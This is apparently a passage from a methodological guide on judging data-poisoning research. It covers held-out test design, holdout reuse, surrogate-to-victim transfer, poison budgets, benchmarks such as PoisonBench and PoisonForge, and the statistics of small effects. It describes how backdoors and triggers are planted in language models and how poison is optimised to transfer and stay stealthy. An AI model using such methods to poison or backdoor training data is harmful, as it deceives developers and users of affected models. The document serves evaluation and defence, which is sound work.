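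*Pick Your Poison* keeps its test prompts out of the search. The researchers used loss on validation prompts to train a model that predicts which sets will work and to choose among the sets they tested. They then reported attack success on a separate test split. *Claudini* (2026), which automates research into attacks on a model's inputs, also evaluates on held-out data. An AI agent repeatedly revises an attack method and receives the method's average loss on a fixed set of training targets. The researchers then use a fixed amount of computation to test every method on targets the agent can't access and, in some experiments, on models it hasn't used. When they tuned existing methods with a conventional automatic search, the loss on the training targets kept falling while the loss on the hidden targets stalled.

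A second prediction can't adequately replace the final measurement. An evaluator might train one model to predict damage during the search and another, on separate data, to check the winner. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examined this practice in research on choosing policies from data and found that it doesn't rule out spurious gains, even when the data come from a randomised trial. The two models can share mistaken assumptions, and the search favours candidates for which those assumptions fail.

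### When a random split is not enough

Randomly dividing the questions into a reward set and a final set tests generalisation only if the poison's effect on one question reveals nothing specific about its effect on another. Near-duplicates break this condition. If the reward questions include "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?" and the final set includes "Name a metal that is liquid at room temperature", poison that teaches one wrong fact will harm both. The damage will seem to generalise because the evaluator has measured the same effect twice.

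Random splitting usually separates related questions, which the evaluator needs to keep together. Suppose 500 questions come from 100 passages, five per passage, and the evaluator assigns each question to one of two halves by tossing a coin. All five questions about a passage land in the same half only 1 time in 16, so about 94 of the 100 passages appear in both halves. Poison that misleads the model about those passages will score well on both. Assigning whole passages to one half or the other fixes this, and groups of near-duplicates need the same treatment.

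Questions can also be related through a topic or a format. What to hold out depends on what the evaluator wants to claim:

| Claim about the poison | What to hold out |
| --- | --- |
| It makes the model wrong about certain facts | New wordings of questions about those facts |
| It harms chemistry as a whole | Whole topics within chemistry |
| It makes the model worse in general | Whole subjects |
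| It harms knowledge however people ask for it | Whole answer formats |

Poison that makes a model favour option A would lower its scores on multiple-choice questions in every subject. Testing on held-out subjects such as history and geography wouldn't reveal that the damage is limited to the multiple-choice format, but testing on questions with written answers would.

Holding out whole subjects leaves fewer independent observations than the number of questions suggests. Suppose the damage on five held-out subjects is 4, 0, 1, 5 and 0 points. The average is 2 points, with a standard error across subjects of about 1.05. With only five subjects, the average has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, and this one is only 1.9. Asking a thousand more questions about each subject wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes from how much the damage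 varies between subjects. The evaluator needs to test more subjects or limit the claim to those five.

### When narrow damage is the goal

Poison that harms only the questions the attacker wanted to affect has not overfitted. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks meant to change a model's behaviour on particular tasks and no others, using 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. With 10 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% across the models. The behaviour spread to other tasks in 0.47% of cases on average across all configurations, and in at most 6.6% in any one configuration. The poisoned models' scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within 1 point of the original models' scores.

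An evaluator who required damage on held-out subjects would have rejected these attacks, even though they are harder for a developer to notice because the damage doesn't spread. The evaluator should instead test such attacks on new prompts for the targeted tasks. An attack that does no damage on those prompts has overfit. These attacks are meant to leave other tasks undamaged, so the evaluator should still measure performance on those tasks but report it separately.

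Researchers have to fix the goal before the search, however. A researcher who set out to damage a model's science knowledge and found damage only in questions about magnets can't then claim a successful attack on magnets, because with 50 topics to choose from, noise alone would make one look badly affected. The researcher can treat magnets as a new hypothesis and test it with new questions and new training runs.

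### Why repeated use wears out a test set

A final question set is no longer held out once its results influence the search. Suppose an evaluator tests the winning poison on it, finds little damage, adjusts the search and tests the next winner on the same questions. After enough rounds, the evaluator will have selected poison that does well on those questions, even if none of them was ever used in the reward.

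Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated random data with 10,000 attributes and assigned each item one of two labels by chance, so that no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They put 10,000 items in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set, which is their term for a test set. They then built a classifier as an ordinary analyst might:

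- They calculated how strongly each attribute correlated with the label in both sets.
- They kept attributes whose correlations had the same sign in both and were larger than a typical chance correlation.
- They took the 500 with the largest correlations in the training set and let them vote on each item's label.

The classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but its true accuracy was 50%. Each check of an attribute had revealed only a little about the holdout set, but 500 small chance effects added up to a 13-point overestimate. The holdout set had 10,000 items, far more than most language-model benchmarks.

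Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the holdout set only through an algorithm. When the analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm compares its values on the training and holdout sets. If the values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the holdout value is close to it. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout value with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

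In a poison search, the reward questions would take the place of the training set and the selection questions that of the holdout set. The method is less practical there. The threshold in the experiment was 4 percentage points, which is too coarse for an evaluator trying to measure 3 points of damage. The theoretical guarantee also requires a lot of questions. Their number has to be at least of the order of

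ln(m/β)/τ²

where m is the number of times the evaluator asks, τ is the tolerated error and β is the chance of exceeding it. For 200 requests, a tolerance of 2 points and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 21,000 questions, before multiplying by an unstated constant and a factor that grows with the budget. (Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings than the theory demands, and they worked.)

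Thresholdout also has a limited budget. It can answer a number of requests exponential in the size of the holdout set, but only if the training and holdout values rarely differ by much. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, points out that Thresholdout can handle at most quadratically many "bad" hypotheses. A poison search that overfits at nearly every step would keep using up this budget.

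The theory does support the simpler habit of revealing as little as possible. Dwork and colleagues show that k yes-or-no answers can lead an analyst to at most 2ᵏ different next steps, which limits the possible overfitting. An evaluator who learns only whether the poison reached 3 points of damage has received one such answer, while one who reads the victim's answer to each final question has received hundreds and should count those questions as reward questions from then on.

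### Poison that works on only one model

A surrogate model, like a set of reward questions, is a sample. It has one set of initial parameters, one order of training data, one size and one architecture, and the victim model may differ in all of them. The search can overfit the poison to quirks of the surrogate's parameters, just as it can to quirks of the reward questions. It therefore makes sense to divide models the same way as questions, using some in the search, others to choose among the finalists, and newly trained ones for the final measurement.

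How much the final models should differ from the surrogate depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know how much bad data its own training procedure can withstand needs to test new random seeds but not another model family, because it doesn't matter for this purpose if the poison fails on other families. Someone who claims that an outsider could poison an unknown model needs to test several families.

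Researchers first dealt with this problem in image classifiers. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, found that poison made with one surrogate network overfitted to that network's parameters at that point in training and failed on newly initialised networks. They wanted a victim network to misclassify one chosen image, which was the only "question", so the poison had to generalise across training runs but not across questions.

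Their search used 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training. At each step, they simulated two training steps on the poisoned data for every network, averaged the attacker's loss over all 24 and adjusted the poison to reduce it. They then trained each network normally for one more pass. Networks that finished training restarted from new random parameters. The poison could therefore do well only if it worked at many stages of training and from many starting points.

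Poison made with one surrogate at a time was ineffective, and the success rate rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. The restarts mattered less. Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 60% with them and 51% without, over 100 victim runs, and call the difference significant. But if each figure comes from 100 runs, the 9-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

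Their experiments also show that an evaluator who stops the search when the surrogate loss levels off can underestimate the attack. The average loss on the surrogates stopped improving after about 25 steps, but when the researchers trained 20 new victims on the poison from each of several later steps, its effect was still increasing after 200 steps.

Poison transferred between architectures, but not equally in both directions. Poison made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but poison made on one of those, VGG13, succeeded much less often on ResNet20. Testing transfer in one direction therefore doesn't establish that two models are interchangeable as surrogates.

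Training many surrogates takes a lot of computation, and three years later He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, proposed a cheaper substitute. Their search starts from one model's parameters θ, looks for the nearby parameters at which the poison works worst, and tries to make it work even there:

minimise over P: max Q(θ + v), over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ

Q is the attacker's loss, v is a change to the parameters and ρ limits the size of v. Suppose one set of poison succeeds 90% of the time at θ but only 20% of the time a short distance away, while another succeeds 70% of the time at θ and 60% of the time a short distance away. An ordinary search would choose the first set, but this one would choose the second, which is better because retraining never returns to exactly the same parameters. Finding the worst v exactly would be difficult, so He and colleagues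 approximate it with a single step along the gradient of Q.

They added this to gradient matching and tested both versions on newly trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 1% of the training images poisoned. The success rate rose from 72.9% to 80.1%. When the permitted change to each pixel was halved, the addition raised it from 35.4% to 48.4%. Based on the errors they report, the first improvement is only about 1.5 times its standard error, but the second is about 3 times. The new method did better than using several surrogates and restarts when the number of surrogates was small, and about as well when it was larger, in much less time.

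The advantage persisted on architectures that the search hadn't used, but the attack became much weaker. Poison made on a ResNet18 succeeded 80.1% of the time on new ResNet18 models and 41.5% of the time on a vision transformer, where ordinary gradient matching had a 36.2% success rate. The drop is unsurprising, because small changes to one network's parameters can't turn it into a different kind of network.

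### Transfer between language models

The evidence on language models is more recent and much more limited. Bouaziz and colleagues tested every combination of surrogate and victim among their three model sizes, using four secrets with one-token responses. Poison made on one size worked on the others, and larger surrogates seemed to produce better poison. For the smallest victim, the probability of doing as well by chance was 8.13 × 10⁻⁴ with the small surrogate, 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ with the medium one and 3.37 × 10⁻¹¹ with the large one.

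These numbers result from getting one, two and three of the four responses into the model's top ten predictions, so the advantage of larger surrogates rests on a difference of one response at each step. Transfer across sizes is well supported, since even one success would be very unlikely by chance. However, all the models shared a tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) and a training recipe, and Bouaziz and colleagues say that transfer to other tokenizers is not guaranteed.

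*Pick Your Poison* tests transfer across model families by selecting sets of poison using only Llama-3-8B, then training nine other models on them. On each model, it compares the best of ten selected sets with the best of ten random sets. The selected sets did better on six of the nine models for each of two backdoors and on four of nine for a third. If the selection had been useless on other models, the selected sets would still have done better on at least six of nine about a quarter of the time for any one backdoor. The results are therefore compatible with either some transfer or none.

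Transfer from small experiments to larger ones on the same model worked better. The researchers trained their predictor on short runs with 100 to 200 clean examples, then used it to choose poison for longer runs with 900 to 1,000 clean examples and larger sets of poison. Attack success averaged 69% over the three backdoors. Random sets averaged 28%, but the comparison is unfair because the 69% comes from the best of about ten sets and the 28% is a mean. The strongest competing method, which also got about ten attempts, averaged 49%.

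Even on the same model, an attack's success can depend on how the training data is batched. The main experiments in *Pick Your Poison* computed every update from the whole training set at once, which makes the results reproducible. When the researchers doubled the amount of clean data and kept the poison fixed, the attack success rate was 0% with this procedure and up to 71%, depending on the seed, with ordinary small-batch training on the same data. Removing randomness from the search makes candidates easier to compare, but the final measurement needs to use the training procedure a developer would use, with several seeds.

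Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor at every model size without using a search to design it. Their result is good evidence that small models can be informative about a fixed attack. It is weaker evidence about optimised poison, because a search on a small model can favour poison that exploits peculiarities of that model.

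## Judging a reported attack

Readers usually see claims about poisoning as one or two numbers, such as a success rate of 90% at a poison rate of 1%. The meaning of these numbers depends on details that abstracts often omit. It helps to check those details in a fixed order, because the later ones are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. For example, a 3-point drop in accuracy is a success if the attacker wanted general damage, but an unwanted side effect if the attacker wanted a backdoor.

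| Check | What remains open if the researchers don't state it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Goal | Whether the reported number measures success at all |
| 2. Attacker's access | Whether an outsider could do this, or only someone who knows the training procedure |
| 3. Budget | How much poison the attacker must supply and how far clean data dilutes it |
| 4. Reward | What the search selected for, and whether a proxy misled it |
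| 5. Final metric | Whether the victim lost knowledge, stopped answering or only confused the scorer |
| 6. Training stage | Whether the effect would be present in a finished model |
| 7. Controls | Whether the poison's content caused the difference |
| 8. Repeats | Whether another training run would give the same result |
| 9. Held-out results | Whether the effect extends beyond the questions and models used in the search |

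A reader can sometimes work out a detail missing from a report. For example, they can calculate the number of poisoned examples from the poison rate and the size of the dataset. But if the researchers never trained a matched clean model, someone would have to train one.

Published papers cover these points unevenly. Fendley and colleagues recorded 34 traits for each of the 65 papers in their review and found few standard measures across tasks. Of the 65 papers, 39 contribute something on how hard the attack is to detect, 35 on whether it survives defences, 28 on how much poison it needs, and only 23 on whether it survives further fine-tuning. (A paper outside one of these groups may still mention a relevant figure.)

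The same word can refer to different measurements. Some researchers call an attack stealthy because its poison is hard to detect, and others because it needs little poison, leaves ordinary performance intact or uses only correctly labelled examples. Persistence is also ambiguous. Fendley's group define it as the attack success rate after later training or a defence, so a backdoor that falls from 100% to 40% is as persistent as one that stays at 40%. If persistence were measured as the fraction of the original success rate that remains, the first backdoor would score 40% and the second 100%.

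### How success depended on the set-up

The clearest warning about test conditions comes from image classifiers. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt four well-known attacks. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope alter training images so that the classifier mislabels one chosen test image. Clean-Label Backdoor and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor make it mislabel images that carry a small patch. The researchers first tested each attack roughly as its inventors had, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. They ran 100 trials for each figure, usually with randomly chosen images:

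| Set-up | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden-Trigger Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard data preparation and optimiser | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| Earlier training on separate data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |

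The standard preparation is to rescale the pixel values and train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, as most developers of image classifiers already do. The optimiser is SGD, which is also a common choice. These choices nearly eliminated the Clean-Label Backdoor. (For Convex Polytope, the paper's main text gives 19%, but its appendix gives 12%.) The changes don't always help the victim, because Convex Polytope worked better when the earlier training used separate data.

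Feature Collision's 92% success rate also depended on the exact target image. When the researchers mirrored that image, the rate fell to 7%, and Convex Polytope's fell to 40%. An attacker who wants a classifier to miss a particular car can't choose which photograph of the car it will process, so the original rates are a poor guide to how often the attack would work.

Some of the original experiments were also very small. "Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks" reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10. If the true success rate is 69%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 15 points with ten trials and 4.6 points with 100.

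Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks under common conditions. In one test on CIFAR-10, the developer trained only a new final layer on top of an existing network, using 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker had the victim's existing network, but in 8.5% when the attacker had to use a different one. The ranking of the attacks also depended on the dataset. Convex Polytope did better than Feature Collision on CIFAR-10 (33% against 22%) but much worse on TinyImageNet (14% against 49%). An appendix gives lower figures for CIFAR-10, in the same order.

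None of these percentages applies to language models, but they show that an attack's success rate depends on the training set-up. A reader who plans to train differently should expect a different rate.

### Budgets as counts and shares

A poison rate of 1% sounds like a complete description of a budget, but it isn't. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% while they enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000:

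| Poisoned images | All training images | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden-Trigger Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Each attack ran in its own original setup, so the trend within a column matters more than a comparison between columns. At the same 1%, Convex Polytope went from always succeeding to usually failing and Clean-Label Backdoor did the opposite, so two teams could both report "1%" and reach opposite conclusions about the same attack.

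The number of poisoned examples is how much an attacker has to produce and place, while their share of the dataset determines how strongly the clean data counteracts them. For example, 100 poisoned examples are about 1% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.01% of a dataset of a million, where a 1% share would take about 10,000. Whether the attack still works at the lower share depends on its goal. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted needed a nearly constant number of documents, whereas the general rise in perplexity that Halder and colleagues measured depended on the share.

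Giving both figures also helps a reader judge whether the budget is realistic. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten kinds of object and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. They also point out that an attacker who controls 10% of one category in a dataset with 1,000 categories controls only 0.01% of the whole.

The reported share of poisoned data also depends on the unit. The 10 poisoned examples in *PoisonForge* were about 1% of the examples but 1.8% of the tokens, because they were longer than the clean ones. The models also trained on each poisoned example six times, once in each pass through the data.

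### What language-model benchmarks standardise

Two benchmarks have brought some of this discipline to language models. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested 22 models on poisoned preference data, mainly with DPO. They poisoned 3% of one dataset to make the models mention a chosen name, and 5% of another to make them worse in one respect, such as honesty. In both cases, the attacker wanted the change to appear only after a trigger. For the first attack, the two scores are

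attack success = mentions with the trigger − mentions by the clean model

stealth = 1 − |mentions without the trigger − mentions by the clean model|

where "mentions" is the share of responses that contain the name. Suppose the clean model mentions a company in 2% of its responses, and the victim mentions it in 62% with the trigger and 3% without. The attack success is 60 points and the stealth score is 99%. The baseline is a matched clean model, so every score already includes the most important control.

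Averaged over four names, attack success ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. For Llama-2-7B alone, it ranged from 4 to 96 points depending on the name. A paper that tests one model and one name could therefore report very low or very high attack success, depending on which ones it chose.

Despite its name, the stealth score measures only the targeted behaviour. A victim model that had lost all its chemistry knowledge could still score 100% if it mentioned the company as rarely as the clean model did.

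*PoisonForge* also tests abilities that the attack doesn't target. It holds the clean data, the targeted tasks and 16 poison designs constant, and measures attack success, spread to other tasks and accuracy on three general benchmarks. According to the paper's summary, general accuracy changes by no more than 1 point, but that figure is an average. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, the largest fall was 2.4 points and the largest gain was 3.4.

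*PoisonForge* reports these figures for only one of the 16 designs. Its measure is suitable, but it compares each model with the same model before any fine-tuning, which is the wrong baseline because it could hide damage or exaggerate it. PoisonBench uses the right baseline, but its measure is too narrow.

*PoisonForge*'s headline result is attack success above 70% for 11 of the 12 models, but this uses each model's best result from the 16 designs. The average was 38.8%. The higher figure is relevant if an attacker can find out which design works best on the victim. It also benefits slightly from luck, because the researchers trained most configurations only once, and their three repeats per configuration usually sampled new responses from the same trained model. When they varied the data seed for three of the models, success for one configuration averaged 64% with a standard deviation of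 16 points.

Ordinary training choices also affect an attack's success rate. Across the 16 designs and three models, success averaged 43.1% when the researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters, and 4.7% when they trained every parameter. They attribute the difference to dilution of the poison's signal, which may be right, but the LoRA runs also used ten times the learning rate, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Computing the training loss on the instructions as well as the responses reduced success from 38.6% to 17.7%. The choice of task had a comparable effect, with averages of 38.8%, 22.0% and 12.3% on three kinds of creative writing.

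### Small average effects

Repeated runs matter most when the claimed effect is small. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe tampering with the training process that is intended to lower the accuracy of a developer's model by only 1 to 3 points. They point out that a drop this small is within the normal variation between runs, so a developer could hardly attribute it to an attack without a controlled comparison. The same variation makes the drop hard for researchers to demonstrate.

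Suppose a test of such an attack covers nine pairs of model and dataset, with three clean runs and three attacked runs for each pair, and finds a mean drop of 1.4 points. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error for one pair is

√(1²/3 + 1²/3) ≈ 0.82 points

and a 1.4-point drop is only 1.7 times as large. Averaging over nine pairs divides the standard error by three, to 0.27 points, and the mean drop is then about five times as large. The experiment would be good evidence that the attack lowered average accuracy on those nine pairs, even if the result for any one of them was unconvincing.

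A claim about other models and datasets needs more evidence, because the drop may vary between model-dataset pairs. If the nine drops have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of their mean is 0.5 points. The mean drop of 1.4 points is 2.8 times as large, which exceeds the 2.3 required with nine pairs. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, the ratio is only 1.7. The nine pairs may also be three models on each of three datasets, so they may not be independent tests. Readers need all nine results, because average drops of 4.2, 0 and 0 points on the three datasets would also give a mean of 1.4, even though the attack would have worked on only one of them.

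The loss could be statistically significant and still be hard to notice. A developer who trains once would get a score 1.4 standard deviations below the clean average, and about 8% of clean runs score lower than that.

Repeats also have to be independent. In a separate backdoor experiment, Rahaman and colleagues tested two software implementations, and the success rates matched to a tenth of a percentage point on all three datasets. They explain that both implementations started from the same trained models and used the same seed, data order and poisoned samples. The match shows that the implementations are equivalent, but it doesn't show how much the attack's success would vary between training runs.

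### An invented report, line by line

Suppose a team announces that its poison "evades filtering and severely damages scientific knowledge", with 95% data retention and a 6-point drop in accuracy. The full paper contains the following details:

| Check | What the team did | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Tried to damage knowledge of science in general | The relevant result is the one on new science questions |
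| Access | Used the developer's own data and training recipe | An outsider might do worse |
| Budget | Added 100 examples to 10,000, of which 95 passed the filter | Both count and share are clear, for this dataset size |
| Reward | Maximised the accuracy drop on 500 questions | The search could overfit to those questions |
| Final metric | Scored multiple-choice answers automatically | Refusals or unreadable answers may explain part of the drop |
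| Training stage | Tested straight after fine-tuning | Later training could weaken the effect or strengthen it |
| Controls | Trained a matched clean model but no filler model | Extra data of any kind may explain part of the drop |
| Repeats | Trained five new clean models and five new victims | Luck in the training runs is unlikely to explain 6 points |
| Held-out results | Found a 1-point drop on 500 new questions from the same pool | The drop is too small to distinguish from zero |

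The 95% retention is not additional evidence of damage. The 6-point drop is probably real for the 500 reward questions, because the standard error for five runs per arm on a fixed set of questions is 0.95 points if the noise is the same as in the earlier calculations.

However, the team's stated goal was general damage, and the best estimate of that is a 1-point drop. The standard error for science questions in general is 1.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 4. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points, half the size of a 1-point drop, would take roughly 30 runs per arm and 10,000 questions.

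The filler control is missing, so filler could account for all of the 1-point drop. It probably doesn't account for much of the 6-point drop, because the two sets of questions come from the same pool, and adding 100 harmless examples should change accuracy on both by about the same amount.

The experiment shows at most that, under this training recipe, adding these 100 examples lowered models' scores by about 6 points on the questions that guided the search. It doesn't establish any damage to scientific knowledge in general, though a moderate amount remains possible.

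### When an attack fails

A developer also cannot conclude from the same paper that the training procedure is robust. The paper's determined search achieved only 1 point of general damage, but any search gives only a lower bound on the possible damage.

How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on the chance that the search would have succeeded if damaging poison existed. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. If the search would find it 90% of the time, a failure lowers that estimate to

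(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

Suppose we estimate a 50% chance that an effective attack exists. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, a failed search lowers that estimate only to 47%. More computation won't help much if the reward is unsound. For example, a search that maximises data retention could examine a million harmless texts and barely change the estimate.

The image benchmark shows how easily a model can look safe when it is tested only against weak attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from scratch with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the data, five of the six attacks succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials, while the sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26%.

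*PoisonForge* similarly concludes that testing a single configuration risks underestimating a language model's vulnerability. The attack success rate for Qwen-3-4B, one of the models tested, averaged 33.7% over the 16 designs but was 84.9% for the best one. The 4.7% average for training every parameter is weak evidence that such training protects a model, because the researchers did not search for poison suited to that kind of training.

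When a search fails to find an attack that works against a defended model, the best way to interpret the failure is to run the same search, with the same reward and amount of computation, against an undefended model. If it fails there too, we learn nothing about the defence. If it succeeds, the defence has at least stopped an attack that works without it. The search against the defended model also has to take the defence into account.
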